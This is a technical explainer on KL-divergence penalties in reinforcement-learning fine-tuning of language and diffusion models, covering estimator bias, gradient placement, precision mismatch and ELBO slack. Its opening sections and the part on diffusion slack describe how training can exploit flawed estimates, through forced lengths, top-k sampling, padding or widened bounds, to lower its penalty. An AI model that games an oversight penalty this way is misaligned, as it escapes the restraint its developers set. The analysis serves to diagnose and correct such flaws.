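Top-k sampling works in a similar way. Suppose $k$ is 2, and the reference policy gives two good tokens 0.45 each and ten bad ones 0.01 each. The trained policy flattens these probabilities to 0.10 for each good token and 0.08 for each bad one. The generator still picks only the two good tokens, half the time each, so k1 is always −1.50, even though the true KL divergence is 1.36. This bonus is limited because the sampled tokens must remain the most likely ones. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, k1 cannot average less than about −10.8 per token, while a forced minimum length sets no such limit.

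The version of the guide quoted on the forum includes another mistake that could be exploited. A program that generates several texts at once fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If it includes the padding in the KL estimate, the policy can increase its reward by giving padding a very low probability.

The k3 estimator gives the policy no bonus. For a forced token in the first example, $r$ is 45 and k3 is 40.2, so 20 such tokens would lower the policy's reward by about 80, and training would strongly discourage them. But 40.2 is still a bad estimate of the true KL divergence, 2.16, and k3 can also be too low. Suppose the reference policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, and the trained policy swaps the last two. A generator that always picks the most likely token writes only the first, for which k3 is zero, so the policy gets neither a bonus nor a penalty for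 the swap, although the true KL divergence is 1.82.

The forced-length case could be exploited because the error is persistent, since the generator follows the same rule at every step, and a larger gap brings more reward. Hugging Face says that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the actual task, but the guide reports no measurements, so the claim rests on practical experience. The arithmetic shows only that the bonus exists. Whether training finds it also depends on the size of the bonus and on how the program computes its updates, because a common method treats each token's penalty as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a $\beta$ of 0.001 for reproducing DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. At that weight, the same 20 tokens would earn 0.076 instead of 7.6.

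A negative KL estimate during training does not by itself show that the model pushed the estimate below the true value. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the k1 estimate fell far below zero as training became unstable, but the likelihoods of diffusion models are also estimates, and the update itself may have been the cause.

### Safer sampling settings

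Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no minimum length, top-k or top-p. (Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$.) The company says it usually has no problems with these settings, and advises anyone who sees a negative KL estimate to return to them. The defaults in nano-verl, a training framework, are similar and also set the sampling temperature to 1.

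A temperature above 1 can lower the estimated penalty because it flattens the probabilities before the generator picks a token. Suppose the generator uses a temperature of 2 for the policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the penalty uses the original probabilities. The generator then picks A two thirds of the time instead of 80%, and the average of k1 falls from 0.193 to 0.008.

A program can also keep a sampling restriction if it computes the penalty from the restricted probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a generator using top-p sampling has to return the probabilities from which it actually drew each token. In the minimum-length example, the program would remove the end token from both models' distributions and rescale the remaining probabilities. Both models would then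 give each remaining token a probability of 0.5, and k1 would be zero.

### When two programs run the same model

Even with the right settings, the probabilities used to generate the text may differ from those used to compute the penalty. Large training runs usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the trainer. The two can compute different probabilities from the same weights, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of operations. BF16, a common number format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1.

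*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified this rounding as the root of the disagreement and proposed FP16, a format with eleven significant bits but a smaller range. But greater precision may not be enough. In tests reported in *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes of this kind did not prevent training from collapsing.

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) measured the disagreement between trainer and generator on a very simple task. Engineers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to finish its answers immediately, with a reward that fell by 1 for every token. The generator used BF16 and the trainer used FP32, a more precise format. Over 100 steps, the two programs' log-probabilities for the same token differed by 0.076 on average. The largest difference in a step was typically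 1.83, a factor of about six in probability. The reward barely improved, from about −101 to −96. With BF16 in both programs, it rose from −109 to −20.

The cause was clipping, a rule that makes the training method ignore a token once its probability has moved far enough since the text was written. The rounding differences looked like such movement, so the program ignored tokens whose probabilities had hardly changed. When the engineers removed the rounding difference from this comparison alone, training worked again. This was a measurement error rather than exploitation, because the model gained nothing from it and failed to learn.

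The disagreement also depends on the type of model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that it stays close to zero in an ordinary model but can be very large for a few tokens in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. Yu and colleagues measured the disagreement in log-odds (the log of a probability divided by its complement) and found it about equally large for likely and unlikely tokens. But the same shift in log-odds changes an unlikely token's probability by a larger proportion. A shift of 0.5 changes a probability of 0.99 by less than 1%, but one of 0.01 by more than a third.

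The formula for k1 gives the size of the error in the KL penalty. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks in which the KL divergence between the two programs was around 0.013 and the reward collapsed at about step 20. If 0.013 is an average per token, k1 would be too low by roughly 0.013 per token, or 13 over an answer of 1,000 tokens. The bonus for that answer would be 1.3 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.013 at a $\beta$ of 0.001. In the Fireworks run, the mismatch harmed training through clipping, which discarded about 45% of the tokens.

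### Does training exploit the rounding?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) comes closest to claiming that a language model does push its estimated KL penalty below the true value. The paper introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM, a standard inference engine. In one pair of runs with a mixture-of-experts model, only the generator differed. The vLLM run improved until step 280, and then its reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534.

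In other runs, KL estimates gave no early warning. With vLLM and a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat. These estimates measured the distance from the recent copy of the policy that generated the text, not from a fixed reference policy. The trainer also recomputed that copy's probabilities itself, so the estimates left out the difference between the trainer's probabilities and the generator's. k1 was even lower than in the VeXact run because positive and negative values cancelled out. The estimates missed a real problem, but nothing suggests that training selected for estimates that were too low.

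When the program used the generator's own probabilities instead, k1 and k3 did rise, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The researchers write that in this case the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer. On this account, updates improve the model as the trainer computes it but not the model that generates text. To test this, they checked whether each update made tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. The probability moved the wrong way for 17.3% of tokens in the first ten steps, and for none with VeXact.

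This shows that some updates don't carry over to the generator. But random rounding errors could also cause this, especially for tokens whose probabilities barely change. A test for exploitation would have to show that training favors updates with unusually large errors, for example by comparing training updates with random updates of the same size.

Errors that grow during training would be another sign, but findings on this differ. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and saw the disagreement between the two programs rise at around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. With a learning rate ten times lower, the disagreement stayed small for much longer. They conclude that it is more than a fixed rounding error, and suspect that training moves the weights into regions where rounding has larger effects. Part of the rise could also come from longer answers, since their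 measure adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, and answers had become three to four times longer by then.

Li and colleagues separated the rounding error from the effect of outdated weights, and found that the rounding error stayed roughly constant while the effect of outdated weights grew. The outdated weights biased the updates, which moved the policy further from the copy generating text, and this biased the next updates more. Their runs lasted only 40 steps and were meant to end before any collapse, so they don't rule out the later rise in rounding error that Zhang and colleagues saw.

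Outdated weights were also more harmful than low-precision ones. Li and colleagues trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic game. A small model solved 46.5% of test problems when the generator and trainer matched. It solved 26.4% when the generator stored its weights in a rough 8-bit format with no correction, and 0.2% when the generator kept its original weights throughout, down from 8.2% before training. Some collapses did not show up in a KL divergence measured on the generator's text, since an outdated generator may never write the passages on which the current policy has gone wrong. The feedback makes the error grow even without selection for a low penalty, so growth alone is weak evidence of exploitation.

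Developers can remove the rounding differences by making the two programs perform the same calculations in the same order. Jiang's system does this, which increased the time per training step by 25% for a 35-billion-parameter model. Over 50 steps it brought no meaningful gain in reward, though the run may have been too short to include the kind of collapse seen elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that uses a single program and one set of weights for both jobs, calculates the final scores for each token in FP32, and has the trainer reuse the generator's choice of experts. Some of its text still comes from outdated weights, because training continues while the model finishes long answers.

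## What happens when the KL estimate is right on average but its gradient is wrong?

Even if the KL estimate is correct on average, a wrong gradient makes training enforce a different penalty from the one the developers intended. In one common setup, the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but with the wrong strength. In others, it only adds noise or even pushes the policy further away.

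A KL estimate can be right on average while its gradient is wrong because training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value, and many training programs compute only part of that gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let $k(y)$ be the number that a formula such as k1 gives for a text $y$. Its average over the policy's own texts is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y)$. A small change in the parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes how often the policy writes each text, and it changes the number that the formula gives for that text, because the formula contains $\pi(y)$. The product rule gives

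$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi\big]}_{\text{through the sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big]}_{\text{through the formula}}$$

The part of the gradient that a program computes depends on where it puts the KL estimate. If the estimate goes in the reward, the program treats $k(y)$ as a constant and subtracts it from the reward. Training then makes texts with a high total reward more likely and texts with a low total less likely, which gives the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. OpenAI used k1 this way for InstructGPT.

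The other option is to put the estimate in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Software then differentiates the estimate's formula for each sampled text. It can't differentiate the random draw that produced the text, so it computes only the part of the gradient that comes through the formula. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, puts the k3 estimate in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same practice in several open-source projects.

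In the earlier two-token example, the policy chooses A with probability $p=0.8$ and B with probability 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The derivative of the true KL divergence with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.386. This is positive, so a correct penalty pushes $p$ down towards 0.5. When $p$ rises, B's probability falls by the same amount, so the part of the gradient that comes from the change in sampling probabilities is $k(A)-k(B)$.

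| Formula | In the reward (through the sampling) | In the loss (through the formula) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| k2 | −0.309 | 1.386 | 1.077 |
| k3 | −0.489 | 1.875 | 1.386 |

These illustrative figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. Of the six placements, only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the true gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that these two agree on average when the text comes from the current policy. The value of k2 is about 11% too low in this example, but its gradient in the loss is exactly right.

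k1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference policy's probability is a constant, so it disappears when the software differentiates $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. What remains is the slope of $\log\pi$, which is 1.25 for A and −5 for B, and 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 is zero. The program pays for a penalty term and gets only noise.

k3 in the loss gives 1.875, which is the gradient of the reversed KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This averages the log-ratio over the reference policy's outputs instead of the trained policy's. Tang and Munos argue that k3 penalises drift here only by accident. The term $r-1$ in k3 averages zero, so one could multiply it by any number without changing the average of the estimate. Doubling it would make the penalty pull twice as hard in the loss, and multiplying it by zero would remove the pull altogether, while the average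 estimate stayed the same.

k3 in the reward has the wrong sign. k3 is large for tokens that the policy has made much rarer than they are under the reference policy, so B gets 0.584 and A only 0.095. Once the program subtracts these numbers from the reward, B scores worse than A, and training makes B rarer still. k1 gives B −0.916, which counts as a bonus, so training makes B more common again.

### How the error grows with distance

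The errors are small near the reference policy and grow as the policy moves away from it. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$.

| Probability of A | True gradient | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.88 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.44 | −2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 49.5 | −44.9 |

A real network changes $p$ through internal scores that have less and less effect as $p$ approaches 1, so its steps would be smaller than these numbers but in the same direction. k3 in the loss is almost correct at $p = 0.6$ and about eleven times too strong at $p = 0.99$. k3 in the reward has almost no effect at first, then pushes the policy away from the reference, more strongly the further the policy has moved.

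When there is a reward, the wrong gradient also changes where training ends. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A's probability settles at 0.88 with the true gradient and at 0.81 with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, the penalty does not restrain the policy on average, and A's probability approaches 1.

Tang and Munos tested the two loss placements on a choice among 100 options, which is small enough to compute the exact gradient. As they used more samples, the error of the correct gradient estimate kept shrinking, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off. They then trained a policy only to reduce its KL divergence, with four samples per update. With k1 in the loss, the divergence rose, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. With k3 in the loss, it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.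 When they added a reward, k3 in the loss led to the policy that is best under the reversed KL divergence rather than the intended objective.

Using k3 in the loss also affects individual tokens unevenly, which the average hides. For each sampled token, the correct method multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi$ by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, whereas k3 in the loss multiplies it by $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. Suppose the reference policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. For A, the k3 multiplier is 0.50 instead of 0.69, and it stays below 1 however far the policy drifts. For B, it is −499 instead of −6.2. Most batches contain no B, so they pull the policy too weakly toward the reference, but a single B causes a very large update. Liu and colleagues expect the weak pull to matter most late in training, when the policy has become much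 more confident than the reference policy.

### The effect of a token on later text

So far the text has been a single token. In a longer text, each token also affects the tokens after it. If a program differentiates the penalty token by token, the resulting gradient leaves out this effect.

Suppose the policy and the reference policy each choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5. After B they continue identically, but after A the policy's continuation has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference policy's. The divergence of the whole text is then 1, and the policy could lower it by choosing A less often. The true gradient with respect to A's probability is 2. A penalty in the loss gives a gradient of 0 for the first token, because both models assign the same probabilities there. Training can still make the continuation after A more like the reference policy's, but the penalty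 doesn't push the policy to choose A less often.

k1 in the reward can include this effect. The program adds up the log-ratios of a token and all the tokens after it, and uses the sum as that token's penalty. Earlier tokens can be left out because their contribution averages zero.

Tang and Munos compared the gradients by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The only goal was to reduce the KL divergence between them, which was large. The correct gradient for each token reduced it, and a gradient that also included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster. Using k3 in the loss made little progress. But when they trained the small model on mathematics problems with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward for a given amount of drift. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close to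 the reference policy, where the KL divergence and its reverse are almost equal. This fits the table above, where the two gradients differ by only 3% at a probability of 0.6.

### Which placements are stable in practice

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison using language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled text from the current policy, so both estimates were correct on average.

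| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | wrong | stable |

If k1 in the loss only adds noise, training should resemble a run with no penalty, apart from occasional instability. The results roughly fit this. Llama became unstable at every weight except 0.1, which is hard to explain by the strength of the penalty. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. (For Qwen at 0.1, the paper's text describes the run as stable, but a figure caption describes it as unstable.) In the stable runs, accuracy was similar to that of training without a penalty.

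The two-token example suggests one possible reason training collapses when k3 is in the reward. Training starts at the reference policy, where this penalty has no effect. Once the reward moves the policy away, the penalty pushes it further instead of pulling it back. Shah and colleagues show that putting k3 in the reward gives the true gradient minus the gradient of the reversed KL divergence for each token, so the subtracted term is the error. But they explain the collapse only in general terms, as a result of high bias and high variance.

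There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, the penalty does not always push the policy away from the reference. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, k3 in the reward pulls the policy back, though too weakly, until A's probability reaches about 0.73. Beyond that, it pushes the policy away. Second, noise could also be to blame, since k3 is sometimes enormous for a rare token. Shah and colleagues found that putting k3 in both the reward and the loss worked well, but this doesn't show whether bias or noise caused the problem. For a single token, the gradients from the two terms add up to exactly the log-ratio times the slope of $\log\pi$, so adding the loss term removes both the bias and the extra noise.

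k3 in the loss is the counterexample to any simple rule that a biased gradient ruins training. Its gradient is wrong, but the reversed KL divergence is also zero only when the two models agree, so training still has a reason to stay near the reference policy. The direction of the error seems to matter more than whether there is one.

Stable training can still produce a worse model. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama also scored higher with k1 in the reward, but its relative gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). K1 in the reward therefore did better in all four comparisons, but its advantage was not consistently larger on unfamiliar subjects.

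The gains are also not direct evidence of a better safeguard, because a penalty that restrains the policy less can produce higher scores. Accuracy generally fell as $\beta$ rose, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no penalty did best. The same $\beta$ may restrain the policy less with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, as in the example where training settled at 0.88 and 0.81. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against the measured KL divergence, as Tang and Munos did. Shah and colleagues measured the reversed KL divergence for Qwen, and it stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as it should with that placement. They say this does not explain the difference in accuracy.

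Shah and colleagues also ran experiments in which outdated copies of the policy generated the text, which makes all four gradients wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic game, with a $\beta$ of 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how far the text generator may lag behind the policy. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. A penalty with a somewhat wrong gradient was better than none, as long as the gradient pointed in roughly the right direction.

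### When k1 in the reward fails

k1 in the reward has the right gradient only if the rest of the training method leaves the reward alone. GRPO does not. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the penalty to the reward before dividing by the standard deviation, and training collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they tried. They show that the division rescales the penalty by a different amount for each prompt. In the extreme case where all five answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and the division scales these differences to a standard deviation of 1. The weight $\beta$ cancels out, so a penalty meant to be very weak determines the whole update for that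 prompt. Shah and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation in their runs with up-to-date text, which may be why k1 in the reward worked for them.

Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's score from the reward alone, then subtract a penalty computed from the summed log-ratios of the current and later tokens. They report the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was right. With their largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, their method reached 96.1% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 90.2% for the usual penalty in the loss and 91.6% for no penalty. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the figures were 45.2%, 22.0% and 27.5%, respectively. With a 4-billion-parameter model, however, the penalty in the loss did better on AIME 2025, at 50.9% compared with 42.2% for their method.

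One of their variants is further evidence that training with k3 in the reward does not always collapse. They replaced k1 with k3 in the summed penalty for their smallest model, which has the same effect as putting k3 in the reward after the normalisation. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the model reached 84.8% on the MATH problems, almost the same as the 85.3% with k1. This weight may have been too small to cause harm. The smallest weight in Shah and colleagues' MATH runs was five times as large.

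### Correcting k3 in the loss

The *DeepSeek-V3.2* correction for outdated text multiplies k3 by the ratio $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the copy of the policy that wrote the text. It also corrects the gradient for each token, even when the text is fresh and $w$ equals 1. The reason is that $w$ contains the current policy's probability, so the software differentiates it as well:

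$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,\big(k_3+1-r\big)\nabla\log\pi=w\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\nabla\log\pi$$

Differentiating $w$ adds the missing gradient term, which comes from the sampling distribution's dependence on the model's parameters. In the two-token example, this changes the gradient from 1.875 to the correct 1.386. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had already noticed that GRPO's penalty lacked the ratio $w$ and proposed the same correction in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

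*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a practical reason for the change. When a sampled token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, the multiplier $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ has no lower limit, which makes updates large and noisy. Over many steps, these updates worsen the model's text and destabilize training. For token B with a probability of 0.001, the correction reduces the multiplier from −499 to −6.2 if the current policy generated the text. If the old copy generated it and gave B a probability of 0.5, $w$ is 0.002 and the corrected multiplier is about −0.01.

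DeepSeek introduced the correction together with other changes to stabilise training, including a rule for discarding some outdated answers, so it is hard to tell how much the correction helped. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. The corrected penalty still treats each token separately, so it does not include a token's effect on later text.

The widely used training framework verl offers a simpler fix. Yao and colleagues describe a setting that computes the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. For text freshly sampled from the current model, the value and the gradient are then both correct on average for each token.

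### Clipping limits speed, not distance

Developers might hope that clipping would contain a faulty penalty. GRPO and related methods multiply each token's score $A$, which says how much better the answer was than others, by the ratio $w$, and maximise

$$\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.5 when the policy wrote it. Training raises that probability until it reaches 0.6. Above 0.6, the expression is constant, so its slope is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update.

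Clipping stops the push but does not pull the policy back. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates for other tokens may still raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, where the clipped expression is just as flat. A KL penalty with a correct gradient would pull the policy back harder at 0.7 than at 0.6. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* that clipping therefore does not enforce an explicit limit on how far the policy moves.

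Clipping also compares the policy with a recent copy of itself rather than the fixed reference policy, so the allowed range resets with each new batch of text. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch goes from 0.01 to about 0.06 in ten batches without leaving the range. If the penalty is included in the reward, clipping applies to it too and can remove the penalty's gradient along with the gradient from the rest of the reward.

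### Misdirection, not exploitation

When the text is sampled from the current policy, k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence on average, wherever the program puts them. Optimization therefore has no persistent estimation error to exploit, and the drift comes from a wrong training step. This is misdirection, whereas exploitation would lower the estimate relative to the true value. With k3 in the reward, training can increase the penalty that is subtracted from the reward. In the two-token example, moving A's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the true KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.37, and the average of k3 rises with it.

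The runs with outdated text are harder to interpret because the estimate's value can be wrong as well as its gradient. Shah and colleagues compared accuracy in those runs but didn't compare estimated KL divergence with true KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results whether exploitation also played a part.

Misdirection is easier to notice, since a plot of the KL estimate would show the policy drifting. k1 is better for this plot, because k3 underestimates the divergence in most batches once the policy has made some tokens very rare. But raising $\beta$ in response may not help. Ziegler and colleagues had their program do this whenever the measured divergence was above the target. With k1 in the reward, a higher $\beta$ strengthens the pull towards the reference policy. With k1 in the loss, it would only add noise. With k3 in the reward, it could push the policy further away, which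 would make the program raise $\beta$ again.

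## What happens in diffusion models, where the likelihood cannot be computed?

In a diffusion language model, the KL penalty is computed from lower bounds on the two policies' likelihoods instead of the likelihoods themselves. The penalty is too low whenever the trained policy's bound is looser than the reference policy's. Training can loosen the trained policy's bound, but the only direct measurement of this comes from a model that generates two tokens. Image models allow a different estimate, which errs by making the penalty too high.

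### Many routes to one text

At each step, a masked diffusion language model gives every blank a probability for each possible token, based on the prompt and the tokens already in place. The model can fill in the blanks in any order, so many routes lead to the same finished text. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of orders for a text of $n$ tokens at $n!$, which is about 3.6 million for ten tokens.

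Suppose a model writes two tokens in random order, and we want the probability of the text AA. If it starts with the first position, it gives A a probability of 0.5 there and then 0.8 in the second position, so the probability of AA in this order is 0.4. If it starts with the second position, it gives A a probability of 0.2 there and then 0.5 in the first position, so the probability is 0.1. The model uses each order half the time, so the likelihood of AA is the average, 0.25. A consistent model would give AA the same probability in both orders, but a real one may not.

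The ELBO averages the logarithms of the route probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Here that gives −1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2, while the true log-likelihood is −1.39. The difference of 0.22 is the slack. It is zero if all routes are equally probable, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one route approaches zero. The ELBO is useful because a program can estimate it from a few randomly masked copies of the text, whereas the true likelihood may depend mostly on a few routes that such a small sample would miss.

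### How slack lowers the penalty

Write $S_\pi(y)$ for the policy's slack on a text $y$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the reference policy's. Each ELBO is the true log-likelihood minus the slack, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\pi(y)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\big(S_\pi(y)-S_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

If the true log-ratio is 6, the policy's slack is 9, and the reference policy's slack is 4, then the estimate is 6 − (9 − 4) = 1. The estimate is 5 too low, so the text counts as having barely drifted from the reference policy.

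At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so the two slacks cancel however large they are. Training can then make them differ, either by widening the policy's slack on the texts it writes or by leading the policy to write texts on which the reference policy's bound is tight. Both errors are persistent, so drawing more masked copies does not remove them.

Several methods reduce only the sampling noise. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* uses the same masks for both models, so some of the sampling error cancels. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* prunes the generation process and proves that this lowers the variance of the likelihood estimate. GDPO replaces random masking rates with two or three fixed ones, but *d-TreeRPO* (2025) points out that GDPO does not account for the difference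 between the bound and the likelihood.

### Punishing a bad answer through its bound

The slack also affects the part of training that increases reward. Many programs use the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood there too, raising it for good answers and lowering it for bad ones. The true log-likelihood is always at least as high as the ELBO, so raising the ELBO is fairly safe, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that the log-likelihood falls. Suppose that AA is a bad answer and an update changes the two routes as follows.

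| | First route | Second route | ELBO, as a probability | True likelihood | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The ELBO falls to about an eighth of its former value, but the model now produces the bad answer more often. The update made the first route more likely and the second almost impossible, and the drop in the second greatly lowers the average logarithm.

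*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two bounds. It still raises the ELBO of good answers, but for bad answers it lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood. The last column of the table shows a simple bound of this kind, the square root of the average squared route probability. The update raises this bound from 0.29 to 0.42, so a method designed to lower it would not have made the update.

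In practice, the protection is weaker. SPG's upper bound works token by token and includes a constant that the program omits because it does not affect the gradient. Without that constant, the computed value may be lower than the true log-likelihood of a long text. The program also takes the logarithm of an average over only a few masked copies, and the result tends to be too low. Wang and colleagues therefore use a mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO for bad answers, which is more stable but no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

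SPG improved on earlier methods by 3.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 27.0% on Sudoku. But it also changed the masking to resemble the way the model generates text, in blocks from left to right, so the upper bound may not explain all of the improvement. The objective also has no KL penalty. A penalty built on the same idea would subtract the ELBO for the reference policy from the upper bound for the policy. If both bounds were valid, this difference could never be below the true log-ratio.

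### The three KL formulas with ELBOs

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* introduced ESPO, a method that treats the whole text as one action and uses the ELBO in place of its likelihood. The paper reports results from training the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model LLaDA on Sudoku with each of the three KL formulas. With k1, the reward rose at first, fluctuated violently and then fell to zero midway through training. It stayed low with k3, while with k2 it kept rising and ended highest.

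k3's failure is the easiest to explain, because its formula contains an exponential and ESPO applies it to a whole text. If the policy's ELBO is 10 below the reference policy's, whether from noise, slack in the bound or a real difference, k3 is about 22,000, while k2 is 50.

The k1 result is more interesting. With exact likelihoods, k1 in the loss has no effect on average, because the slope of $\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own texts. With ELBOs, the slope of the slack remains:

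$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\pi(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla S_\pi(y)\big]$$

Training lowers the penalty, so on average this term moves the parameters in the direction that widens the slack fastest. The estimated KL divergence falls without the policy moving any closer to the reference policy. The fall has no natural stopping point, because k1 can become more negative as the slack widens. This could explain why ESPO's k1 run collapsed.

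k2 limits the damage. In the earlier example, with a true log-ratio of 6 and a reference slack of 4, widening the policy's slack lowers k2 only until that slack reaches 10. There the two ELBOs are equal and k2 is zero, and any further widening raises it again. The penalty can still be far too low, but training has no reason to make the slack ever wider.

The k1 collapse has other possible causes. ESPO makes eight updates per batch of texts, so most updates use text from an outdated copy of the policy. On such text, k1 in the loss also lowers true likelihoods. Shah and colleagues often saw instability with k1 in the loss in ordinary language models, which have no slack. Measuring the slack during the ESPO run would distinguish these explanations.

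### Has anyone measured the slack growing?

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *DiPOD*. They trained a model that writes two tokens, each A or B, in random order, which is small enough that they could compute the exact likelihood, and therefore the slack, at every step. When they used the ELBO for all answers, the slack grew substantially during training. With SPG, the slack grew less but was still substantial.

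The comparison with SPG suggests that lowering the ELBO of bad answers caused part of the growth in slack. But growth alone would not prove that training selected for slack. Slack cannot be negative, so if a model starts with very little, almost any change will increase it. Random updates of the same size would be a useful control. The experiment was also about reward, so it does not show that training widens a policy's slack in a way that lets it avoid a KL penalty.

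As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues add a term to each update that raises the ELBO of all the policy's recent texts, good and bad. By the formula above, such a term does not change the likelihoods of fresh texts on average and only tightens the bound. It is k1 in the loss with the sign reversed. In the two-token model, the term limited the slack with both the plain ELBO and SPG.

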